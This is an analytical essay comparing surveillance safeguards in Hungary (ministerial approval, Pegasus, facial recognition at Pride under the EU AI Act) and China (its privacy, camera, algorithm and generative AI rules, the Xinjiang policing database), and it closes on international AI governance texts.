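In Hungary, judges approved secret surveillance in criminal investigations, but the justice minister approved it in national security cases. In 2011 the government extended the national security procedure to a new counter-terrorism police force, which could search homes secretly, open letters and read electronic messages with the minister's approval. Each approval lasted up to 90 days, and the minister could renew it.

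Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, who worked for a watchdog organisation that often criticised the government, feared they could become targets of surveillance. Hungary's Constitutional Court rejected most of their complaint in 2013, though it said the minister had to give reasons. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016).

Hungarian law let the force ask for surveillance of a "range of persons" without defining the range, so a request could cover almost anyone. The force did not have to give the minister evidence supporting its request. The minister, as a politician responsible for government policy, was badly placed to judge whether the surveillance was strictly necessary. British ministers also approved interception, but inspectors and a tribunal could examine the files. The Hungarian minister reported twice a year to a parliamentary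 committee, but these reports did not help people who suspected they were under surveillance.

Officials may well have followed the ministerial approval procedure each time, so the safeguard was not symbolic in the narrow sense, but following it proved very little. Hungary kept the procedure after the Court's earlier judgment, and in *Hüttl v. Hungary* (2022) the Court found another violation under the same system.

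### Pegasus and the data protection authority

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets its operator read messages on an infected phone and switch on the microphone. In July 2021 the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36, working with an international group of journalists, reported that a leaked list of possible targets contained about 300 Hungarian numbers, including those of journalists, lawyers and an opposition mayor. Amnesty International's technical laboratory found traces of the spyware on several phones. That November a senior member of Orbán's party, Fidesz, confirmed that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus.

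Hungary's data protection authority opened an investigation in August 2021 and reported in January 2022. Unlike journalists or the targets' lawyers, it could inspect classified files. It concluded that the security services had met the legal conditions for surveillance, including approval from outside the service, in every case it examined. It found no sign of unlawful surveillance.

The authority's finding may have been correct and still have settled very little. The authority assessed the surveillance against Hungarian law, which let a minister approve surveillance of a journalist on broad national security grounds without needing to see evidence. The European Court of Human Rights had condemned this arrangement six years earlier. An audit against that law can show that the minister signed an approval, but not that there was a good reason for it, and the public could not check the reasons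 because the files remained secret.

The authority's history gave people further reason for doubt. Hungary created it in 2012 and ended the previous data protection commissioner's term early. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that cutting the term short had breached the independence that EU law requires of such a regulator.

The government had insisted since the first reports that any surveillance was lawful, and it could now cite a regulator who agreed. In June 2022, prosecutors closed a separate investigation after they also found no unauthorised surveillance. These conclusions shifted the dispute from whether the state should spy on journalists to the much easier question of whether officials had completed the procedure.

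It is harder to show that they persuaded anybody. Fidesz won the April 2022 election, but voters had many other reasons for their choice. The European Parliament was not satisfied and, having held its own inquiry into spyware, called on Hungary in 2023 to establish independent oversight. The clearest effect was inside Hungary's institutions, where no official faced consequences.

### Five candidates for one face

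On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament changed the law to ban assemblies that depict or promote homosexuality or gender transition. The main target was Budapest Pride, the annual march for LGBTQ rights. The changes, which took effect on 15 April, were passed within 24 hours and without public debate, according to the *Legal analysis* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups.

The same package let police use facial recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking. They had been able to use it in criminal investigations since 2015 and, since 2024, for petty offences that carried a custodial sentence. Attending a banned march became a petty offence, with a fine of up to €500. According to the *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written for the United Nations by Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki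 Committee, anyone who covered their face at a demonstration to avoid the cameras risked up to a year in prison.

Hungary's forensic institute keeps a register of biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of faces. It makes them from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from some criminal and asylum records, so the register covers most adults, whether or not the police have ever had an interest in them. The institute then deletes its copies of the photographs, but each template has a code that links it to the original in another government database.

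In a criminal case, the police send a picture to the institute, where staff compare it with the register. EDRi says the institute reports a match only if two experts independently reach the same conclusion. For petty offences, the police connect directly to the system, which automatically converts the picture and returns the codes of the five closest templates. A police officer then requests the photographs and decides which, if any, shows the suspect.

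If the five codes belong to five people, at least four of them did not commit the offence. The officer's choice is a human check on the software, but a much weaker one than review by two trained experts working separately.

No judge approved the search. The police had to open petty-offence proceedings first, but they could do that themselves, apparently on the spot, and the law did not limit how many people one set of proceedings could cover. Having to open proceedings could still have stopped an officer from looking up a stranger out of curiosity, if anyone inspected the files. It offered little protection to a crowd at a banned march, where the officer could suspect everyone present of the same offence.

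Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the police, ministries and other bodies for the name, accuracy and capacity of the system's software, but they refused to provide this information. The police said they kept no figures on wrong identifications. In July the organisation complained to the data protection authority, which had previously cleared the use of Pegasus.

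### What stopped the police at Budapest Pride

The government mostly defended the law by citing children's rights. A statement from Sándor Palace, the office of Hungary's president, described the law's purpose as protecting children from content that could harm their development. The act, as published on the official legal database njt.hu, also requires the state to spend the fines on child protection. None of this relied on a claim that safeguards would limit the use of facial recognition.

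A constitutional amendment went further by placing children's right to protection and moral development above every other right except the right to life. The three organisations read this as letting the state restrict assemblies without applying a proportionality test. A government with enough seats to change the constitution can therefore prevent courts from testing whether its restrictions are proportionate.

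In May 2025 the Hungarian police accepted a small rainbow march and then, less than two weeks later, prohibited a larger one with the same message. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, overturned the ban, but too late for the organisers to hold the event safely on the planned day. They chose another date, which the police treated as a new notification and also banned. After several more rounds, the court upheld the ban.

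Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June because the city's opposition mayor hosted it as a municipal event. About a quarter of a million people came (Robson, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*). The police did not intervene, and the authorities announced they would not open petty-offence proceedings against participants. Without such proceedings, the new law gave the police no basis for matching the marchers' faces.

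The mayor's support and the size of the crowd probably protected people more than any legal safeguard did. Processing a quarter of a million fines would have been difficult, and the government faced an election within a year. Pécs, a smaller city in the south, had no such protection. Police banned its Pride march, the Kúria upheld the ban, and the organiser went ahead anyway. The police questioned him as a criminal suspect and recommended that prosecutors charge him.

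The three organisations argue that the threat of facial recognition deterred people from attending marches. It probably did deter some people, especially those who had not told their families or employers about their sexuality. But attendance in Budapest shows that the law did not deter everyone, and it may have drawn others who came to protest against it.

### Whether a delayed match counts as "real-time"

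The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 restricts remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Its strictest rule, Article 5(1)(h), prohibits police from using it in real time in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

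Even in those cases, a national law must allow the use, a judge or an independent authority must approve it, and the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. In an emergency the police may begin without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, but enforcing fines for attending a march does not fit that exemption.

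Hungary's law could not meet these conditions. Marchers faced a fine and organisers at most a year in prison, below the four-year threshold. The law also did not require independent approval for a search. The legal dispute is therefore about whether the prohibition applied.

A spokesperson for the European Commission told Euronews (2025) that this depended on whether the police used the software live or after the event. The Act defines real-time use as capturing, comparing and identifying without "significant delay". The definition also covers short delays, so that police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines, as EDRi quotes them, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place.

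Suppose an officer films the front of a march at noon, sends a still from the recording to the system, and receives five possible matches at ten past twelve. Because a march can last for hours, the person in the picture is likely to be a few streets further along, where the officer's colleagues could stop him. EDRi argues that this counts as real-time use even though the software analyses only single pictures, and the definition seems to support that. If the officer sends the picture the following Tuesday, the prohibition almost certainly doesn't apply.

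EDRi also argues more broadly that the Hungarian law breaches the Act because it allows fast identification and does not require the police to wait. This argument is less convincing because the Act prohibits a use of technology, and a law that allows a prohibited use does not show that it took place. EDRi's case rested partly on assumptions about how police worked, including that they could connect to the system during a demonstration. EDRi had asked the police to confirm these assumptions, but they would not disclose how the system operated, so outsiders could not establish the fact on which its legality depended.

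The prohibition covers "law enforcement", which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences, so Hungary could argue that it does not apply to attending a banned march, which was only a petty offence. EDRi replies that Hungarian data protection law includes petty offences in its definition of law enforcement. However, that definition lists them separately from crimes, which gives the government's argument some support. EDRi's stronger argument is that European courts look beyond the national label to the nature of the offence and the penalty, and these fines were meant to punish. Cameras used to find the organisers, who had committed a crime under Hungarian law, would also scan everyone else.

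If the government won that argument, a marcher would have less protection than a suspected terrorist because he had done something less serious. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports that civil liberties groups asked the European Commission to begin proceedings against Hungary over the alleged breach.

Identification after the event is subject to milder rules, which did not yet apply in June 2025. They require police to obtain approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours of using such a system, and they forbid untargeted use with no link to a crime. But police do not need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to an offence. Police who have a photograph of an unknown person at a banned march could try to rely on that exception. The stricter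 rules on live identification would then help people whom police might stop in the street, but would do little for those who are fined by post.

Other European law could still protect him. Michael Veale, a legal scholar, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that child protection was unlikely to justify the measure under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin* also counts against identifying peaceful protesters in this way, whether live or afterwards.

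### After the April 2026 election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election with a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite almost any law. That same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restriction on showing homosexuality to minors, which the march ban relied on, breached EU law.

The police accepted Budapest Pride in June 2026 although parliament had not repealed the ban. In *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”*, an article for the Hungarian weekly HVG, Vatai (2026) treats the change of government as the obvious explanation. The Luxembourg ruling may also explain the decision, because it gave the police a legal reason not to apply the ban. In either case, marchers depended on how officials chose to treat the law.

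HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that six human rights organisations asked parliament to repeal the Pride ban and the related fines, and to restore the earlier facial recognition law. They also asked for a public consultation on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology.

On 13 October Hungary's parliament removed the references to homosexuality and gender identity from the child protection law, with Fidesz voting against, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). The ban on marches relies on a reference to that law, so the change should leave the police without their old ground for prohibiting Pride, even if the assembly law stays the same.

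Facial recognition for petty offences does not depend on the child protection law. The government's bill amended six acts, on child protection, advertising, criminal records, the media, public education and elections (Ancsy, 2026, *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot*). It did not amend the law on facial recognition, so the wider power appears to have survived the repeal of the rule it was created to enforce. A later government could use it against people at any demonstration where the police can find a petty offence, such as blocking traffic.

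The bill also did not change the national security law under which a minister approves surveillance, ten years after *Szabó and Vissy*. Reforming that law would require the new government to give up one of its own powers, whereas dropping the ban on Pride required little sacrifice and undid an unpopular part of Orbán's legacy. Robson reports that the EU had meanwhile agreed to release €4.2 billion in frozen funds after the Commission found progress on several rule-of-law concerns. The funds give the EU some influence over what Hungary reforms, but that influence will shrink once the money is paid out.

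## China's domestic rules on AI and facial recognition

In April 2019 Guo Bing, who taught law at a university in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a local wildlife park for himself and his wife. Pass holders entered by fingerprint. That October the park told them to register their faces instead, and Guo sued.

A district court ruled in November 2020 that the park had broken its contract by unilaterally changing the entry method, and that taking the couple's photographs went beyond what fingerprint entry required. It ordered the park to pay Guo 1,038 yuan (about US$160) and delete his facial data. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprints as well. Neither court barred parks from using facial recognition, and Guo failed to have the park's entry notices declared invalid.

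China has since adopted a national law on personal information and several narrower rules on cameras, facial recognition and AI. These place real duties on companies like the wildlife park. Most of the rules on personal data and cameras also cover the police, but the police usually check their own compliance.

### Six sets of rules

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls online content. It shares much of the work with the police and other ministries.

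| Rules and starting date | Who must comply | Who checks | What the public can see | What a citizen can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, November 2021 | Companies, individuals and state bodies that decide how to use personal data | The CAC and other ministries, each in its own field | Privacy rules and penalties, but not impact assessments | Ask for a copy or deletion, complain, sue |
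| Regulation on public security video, April 2025 | Bodies that run cameras in public places | The police | Signs near the cameras | Ask the operator to show relevant footage, report violations to the police |
| Facial recognition measures, June 2025 | Anyone who processes faces, except for research or training algorithms | The CAC, the police and other data protection departments | Notices and signs | Refuse to verify identity by face, complain |
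| Algorithm rules, March 2022 | Online services that recommend, rank or generate content | The CAC, the police and other ministries | A filing number and a published description, for influential services | Switch off personal recommendations, complain |
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Services open to the public | The CAC, the police and other ministries | The service's intended users and uses | Complain |
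| AI ethics review measures, spring 2026 | Organisations whose AI work carries ethical risks | Their own committees, plus outside experts for listed projects | No duty to publish reviews | Report violations |

The first of these laws has the strongest language on necessity. Under the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, translated by DigiChina), anyone handling personal data must collect as little as the purpose allows and use the method that affects people's rights least. Handling data on biometrics, religious beliefs or location requires a specific purpose, a real need and strict protection.

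An organisation must also write an impact assessment before it handles such data. The assessment covers whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how they affect people, and whether the protection suits the risk. This is close to a proportionality test, but the organisation that wants the data carries it out. The organisation must keep the assessment for three years, and regulators can demand to see the records, but the law does not require it to publish them.

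Article 33 of China's Personal Information Protection Law applies the law to state bodies, whereas Russia's 2022 biometric law exempts police work. A Chinese state body must stay within its legal powers and may not collect more data than its duties require. But state bodies and companies face very different penalties. A company that commits a grave violation can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual revenue, and its managers can be banned from senior posts. If a state body fails to meet its obligations under the law, the body above it or a data protection department orders it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face sanctions.

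### A shopping centre's face gate

Suppose a shopping centre has had thefts from its members' car park, and the owner wants a gate that opens when it recognises a member's face. China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, require the owner to write an impact assessment before switching the gate on. They also require facial recognition equipment in public places to be necessary for public security. Preventing theft might meet that condition, but shortening the queue would not.

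The owner must then tell members who will hold their face data, why, for how long and with what possible effects. If the gate relies on consent, each member must give it separately and can later withdraw it. A member who refuses must have another convenient way in, such as a card, and staff may not pressure or trick people into using the gate. This rule would have helped Guo in 2019, when the park offered pass holders no alternative.

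The gate must normally store the faces on the device and not send them over the internet. The owner can't use them to work out which shops a member visits. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, official English text) limits the use of images and identification data from public places to maintaining public security, unless the person separately consents to another use.

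Once the owner of a facial recognition system has stored 100,000 people's faces, they have 30 working days to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) at the provincial level or higher. The filing must include the impact assessment, which no outside body will have received before. The system may have been running for years by then, so the filing is not a form of prior authorisation, and owners who stay below the threshold never have to file. The filings give the regulator a list of the largest private collections and a record to compare with what inspectors find.

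A member who suffers harm can complain or sue. The owner must pay compensation unless he can prove he was not at fault, which helps members considerably because they cannot inspect the company's computers. Prosecutors and designated consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many members at once.

The measures encourage organisations to check faces through the national population database or the state's online identity service, so that they collect and store less facial data themselves. This would protect members if the shopping centre suffered a leak. However, it would also mean that a state system checks a person's identity when they enter the car park, which could leave a government record of when they arrived.

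### The same faces on a police camera

Outside the shopping centre, the police run cameras that compare everyone crossing the square with a watchlist. The same law and measures cover these cameras, but several of the duties do not apply here.

Chinese police don't need consent to check a face against a watchlist, because the law allows any processing that is necessary for a statutory duty. People also can't insist on showing a card instead, because the duty to offer an alternative applies to identity verification, which compares a face with one record, and a watchlist search compares it with many. The police must normally put up a sign, but they don't have to tell a person about a search if doing so would impede their work. The person then also loses the right to a copy of the data.

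The limit to public security purposes still applies. It stops a shop from using its security cameras for advertising, but it has little effect on the police because almost everything they do could count as public security.

Neither the law nor the measures exempt the police from the impact assessment, and the duty to file after reaching 100,000 faces contains no exemption for them either. But the police do not have to publish the assessment, so outsiders cannot check whether they wrote one or whether it ever led them to abandon a camera.

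The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a separate regulation on public cameras in January 2025. lcbackerblog's *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) reproduces the Chinese text with an English translation. Local governments install the cameras on main roads and squares, while the managers of shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations install their own to official standards. The regulation bans cameras in toilets, changing rooms, dormitory rooms and hotel bedrooms.

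Whoever runs a system must report its location, the number and type of cameras and the storage period to the county police within 30 days of switching it on. The shopping centre therefore reports to an outside authority, while a police force that runs the cameras on the square reports to the police. The police also inspect how everyone builds and uses such systems, supervise their own officers, and receive citizens' reports of illegal cameras. If officers break the rules, a higher police body or another competent department orders them to correct the problem and disciplines those responsible.

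Operators must keep a log of everyone who views or retrieves footage, with the person's name, employer and reason. Such a log, which Russia's wiretapping system lacked, could expose an officer who looks up his former wife. Police and other state bodies that want footage must follow the procedures in other laws and take no more than their duties require, but the regulation itself does not require a judge's approval.

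The regulation requires anyone installing a camera near a military zone or a state body that handles secrets to get that body's agreement first, but it gives people who live beside the square no such right. Installers who don't get the body's agreement lose the equipment and pay the same range of fines as someone who hides a camera in a changing room.

The text also barely mentions facial recognition. Its only reference to faces is in a requirement that people who lawfully publish footage protect sensitive details. It sets no rules for who may go on a watchlist, how serious an offence must be, or what an officer should do before acting on a match. In announcing the regulation, the State Council still presented it as a protection for citizens, saying it would "better protect personal privacy while safeguarding public security".

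### Algorithms that have to be filed

The 2022 algorithm rules are the most visible to the public. Under the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), as translated by DigiChina, an online service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file the type of algorithm it uses, its own assessment of the algorithm and a description for publication within ten working days of starting. If the filing is complete, the CAC issues a number within 30 working days, which the service must display with a link to the published information. Anyone can look up filings online, according to China Justice Observer.

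Regulators grant a number if the papers are complete, so having one does not mean that an official examined the algorithm and found it fair. Regulators can carry out a separate security assessment and order changes. Fines under the rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is little for a large platform, but regulators can use other laws with higher penalties.

Users have the right to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and to delete the labels that a service uses to profile them. Delivery platforms must protect workers' pay and rest when they use algorithms to assign jobs, and shops may not use algorithms to charge people unreasonably different prices. However, DigiChina notes that the final version dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

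China's rules on recommendation algorithms cover online services that provide information to users, so they do not apply to a police watchlist used in a public square. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists them as the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* and classes them as applying mainly to the private sector. The rules require a video app to disclose something about how it selects clips, but they do not require police to disclose how their software chooses whom to stop.

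### Political content in the safety test

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The government says it gives equal weight to development and security. The first duty listed in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", which includes not inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the nation's image. The duties that follow concern discrimination, intellectual property, other people's rights and accuracy.

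A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these duties into a test. Its drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, along with Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and CSET's translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), mostly uses "safety".

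The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of socialist values, contains eight risks, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial wrongs, individual rights such as privacy, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine.

To prepare for the test, a company builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum number of keywords for privacy. The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. The model passes if at least 90 per cent of its sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. The pass mark covers all the risks together, so a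 result of 92 per cent does not show how well the model protects privacy.

The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The chatbot must discuss these subjects while avoiding the listed risks. An earlier version, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions in a sample and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. Companies could run the assessment themselves if their responsible managers signed it.

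CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely. But the political part of the standard appears to affect what companies release. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Xi Jinping, or repeated official positions. Wang, who also criticises China's international proposals on AI, describes information control as a core design requirement of the domestic system.

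This test sets real requirements, but its political part restricts what companies may let people read, on the state's behalf, and places no limits on the state itself. The same document contains checks on ethnic discrimination, personal data and illegal training material that a democratic regulator might well want. A company that reports passing its safety assessment has passed both kinds of check, but a foreign customer could not tell from the word "safety" alone that some of them are political.

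The 2023 measures do not cover models that an organisation uses internally without offering them to the public. A police force could therefore use its own model to summarise reports on residents without filing the model under these rules.

### Ethics committees inside the organisation

China has required ethics committees for some AI research since 2023. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, the subjects that need review include AI models that can manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger human life. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) records that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted more detailed rules for AI on 20 March 2026. They published the rules in early April.

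Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the rules in full. For an ethics review, the head of a project submits the plan, data sources, expected users and an assessment of the ethical risks to the organisation's committee. At least five committee members meet, including experts in technology, ethics and law. They consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy, and normally decide within 30 days. They can demand changes or reject the project, and must generally review an approved project again within a year.

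The organisation must let its committee work independently, but it also sets up and funds the committee. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre instead. The centre cannot both review a project and re-examine it, which is a sensible protection against it confirming its own opinion.

Government-organised experts must re-examine three kinds of project: systems that merge humans and machines and significantly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The list does not name facial recognition or policing. Projects may skip the re-examination if the rules on algorithms or generative AI already make ethical compliance a condition of approval.

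The developer of the shopping centre's gate would probably need its own committee's approval if the software posed ethical risks, but outside experts might never review it. It is less clear whether the measures apply to the police. They cover research, development and "other activities", which may or may not include buying a finished system, and ministries can write special rules for their own fields. Organisations register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the measures only require government departments to share that information with each other.

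CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the draft as requiring committees to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The final criteria are worded less bluntly, but they start from a concern with public order as well as human dignity. A committee could follow them conscientiously and decide that software for finding protesters serves public order.

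### The policing database in Xinjiang

The most detailed evidence of how Chinese police have used such software comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Since about 2016, police there have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database that combines records about residents and alerts officers to people it marks as suspicious. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign organisation, obtained a copy of the officers' phone app, had the German security company Cure53 reverse-engineer it, and published the results in May 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

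The platform combined information from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles and identity cards with records of everyday life such as electricity use. Officers used the app to add a person's height, blood type, religious practice and foreign contacts. The app prompted officers to look out for behaviour such as using unusually large amounts of electricity, avoiding the front door, having little contact with neighbours and enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque. The app also searched for 51 internet tools that it treated as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting round censorship.

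When somebody in Xinjiang bought petrol for a car registered to another person, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) app sent a nearby official to find out why. The official entered the explanation, recorded whether the person seemed suspicious, and indicated whether the police should investigate further. This human review of the machine's alert must have cleared some people who had borrowed a car, but the reviewer belonged to the same system that raised the alert. Human Rights Watch described no step at which a judge approved the inquiry or the person could see and contest the data.

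In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to camps for what the government calls education and training, and criminally detained another 706. The high proportion sent to camps suggests that the human reviewers did not filter out many of the alerts.

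In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and found that the stated reasons for detention were mostly lawful, non-violent behaviour. The platform had flagged one woman for links to a sensitive country because she had received four phone calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

China justifies its security measures in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism, separatism and religious extremism, and describes the camps as vocational training centres. Chinese officials dismissed the leaked documents as fabrications. The threat was real, since attackers killed dozens of people at a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, in May 2014. Preventing such attacks is a legitimate aim for surveillance, but it does not make someone's use of a back door reasonable evidence against them.

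The analysis of the app shows what officers recorded and what tasks they received, but not the full method the central system used to select people. Most of this evidence also dates from before November 2021, when the personal information law took effect, so it cannot show that anyone broke that law.

A judge who applied the law's rules on religious belief, location data and minimum necessary collection to the Xinjiang platform would have to rule against much of it. But the law also lets police act without consent and without notifying individuals where notice would impede their work, and it leaves correction partly to the body above them. That internal supervision could catch an officer who sold a neighbour's file. But the region's leaders had ordered the campaign in Xinjiang themselves, so supervisors would have no reason to object to the database's purpose.

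### Strict with companies, lenient with the state

Guo's case was one of several successes for privacy in China. In July 2021 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that let residents refuse to use facial recognition to enter their own housing compound and demand another way in. A year later the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi just over 8 billion yuan for violations that included excessively collecting 107 million pieces of passengers' facial data. DiDi had also angered regulators by listing its shares in New York, so privacy was probably not the only motive for the fine, but it was large enough to give other companies good reason to take notice.

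Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies how Chinese AI rules are made, has argued that outsiders are wrong to dismiss them as irrelevant. The record of enforcement against companies supports him, since the rules have forced firms to delete data and pay very large fines.

The rules can also apply to officials. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which stopped them from moving around freely. Many of these people had no infection and were in the city, or trying to get there, to protest over frozen bank deposits. Communist Party investigators later punished five officials. The response was more than symbolic, but it came after the misuse had become a national scandal, and from the Party's disciplinary body rather than a court or an independent data regulator.

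China's rules on police surveillance are weak mainly because no one can use them against a campaign that the leadership wants, not because they exempt the police as Russia's do. The camera regulation does not require a judge's prior approval, and the police and their superiors apply the necessity rules themselves. The legal texts do not show whether officers follow those rules in routine cases, so the evidence does not support calling all of them symbolic.

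Strict rules for companies may help to legitimise the state's surveillance. The legal scholar Mark Jia argues in *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024) that China's leaders use privacy law to present themselves as protecting citizens from intrusive companies, criminals and local officials, which can soften criticism of the central government's own intrusions. If he is right, the law has to protect people in ordinary cases for this to win them legitimacy, much as E. P. Thompson said of law in general.

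Jia's explanation fits the way the State Council announced the camera regulation, but it explains the government's motives better than the public's response. In an online survey that Genia Kostka and colleagues published in 2021, Chinese respondents were more accepting of facial recognition than those in Germany, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise the government in a questionnaire. The researchers collected the answers in 2019, two years before the personal information law, so that law cannot explain the acceptance they found.

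## International agreements that leave safeguards to each state

China's privacy law requires the owner of a facial recognition gate to write an impact assessment before using it. China's proposals for governing AI internationally are less specific. They call on governments to assess risks, protect privacy and keep AI under control, but leave each government to decide how.

A United Nations treaty on cybercrime and a European convention on AI also leave important safeguards to national law, and democracies helped write both. Such clauses do little harm in countries where judges can refuse police requests, but elsewhere they can let a government certify that its own surveillance is restrained.

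### The wording of China's proposals

China's main proposal is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a few pages of principles that President Xi Jinping presented in October 2023. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a longer document with thirteen points, followed in July 2025. The closest Western equivalent is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in 2024. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy democracies. None of the three documents is legally binding.

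| Subject | OECD recommendation | China's 2023 initiative | China's 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI developers and users should respect them | "Rights and interests" of humanity and of various groups | "Rights and interests" of women and children |
| Rule of law | Included | Absent, though suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to | Absent, apart from compliance with international law |
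| Democracy | "Democratic values" | One of humanity's "common values" | Absent |
| National sovereignty | Absent | Suppliers should respect it | A guiding principle |
| Privacy and discrimination | Both included | Both included | Both included |
| Human control | Human oversight, and ways to override a system | AI should always remain under human control | "Controllability" |
| Checks on systems | Traceability and risk management | Testing, ethics review, and technology that people can review, monitor and trace | Risk assessment, regular safety assessment and traceability |
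| People harmed by a system | Should have the information to challenge its output | Absent | Absent |

Most safeguard terms appear in both the Chinese and the OECD texts. But neither Chinese document uses the phrase "human rights" or gives any role to people who want to dispute a system's conclusions about them. Wang also notes that the 2025 plan omits access to information and freedom of expression.

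The two sides can use the same words for different purposes. The OECD recommends human oversight as a way of respecting human rights and the rule of law. The Chinese initiative mentions human control in a passage about making AI explainable, accurate and predictable, qualities that concern whether the technology works as its operators intend. A police officer who picks a protester's face from a list of matches keeps the software under human control in that sense. Likewise, a ministry could use a traceable system to check on its own officers without letting outsiders see the records.

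The OECD text is also a weak standard for surveillance. It does not mention the police, judges, audits or independent regulators, and it softens several duties with phrases such as "where feasible and useful". Hungary was an OECD member throughout Viktor Orbán's time in office, and the recommendation did not prevent its 2025 law on facial recognition. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text. Governments evidently find it easy to endorse human rights language when nobody checks what they do afterwards.

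Under China's 2023 initiative, which emphasises sovereignty, a company selling AI abroad should strictly follow the laws of the buyer's country. This gives citizens no protection from their own government. If the law lets police search for the organisers of a peaceful march, the initiative would give the seller no reason to refuse. The same principle could protect a small country from a foreign supplier that copied its citizens' data or meddled in its elections, and the initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs.

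The 2025 plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could eventually matter more than the general principles. Through these platforms, one country could presumably accept another's test results. China's safety test for chatbots is partly political, so a country that accepted a passing result from China could also import the political standard.

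### An organisation with 38 founding members

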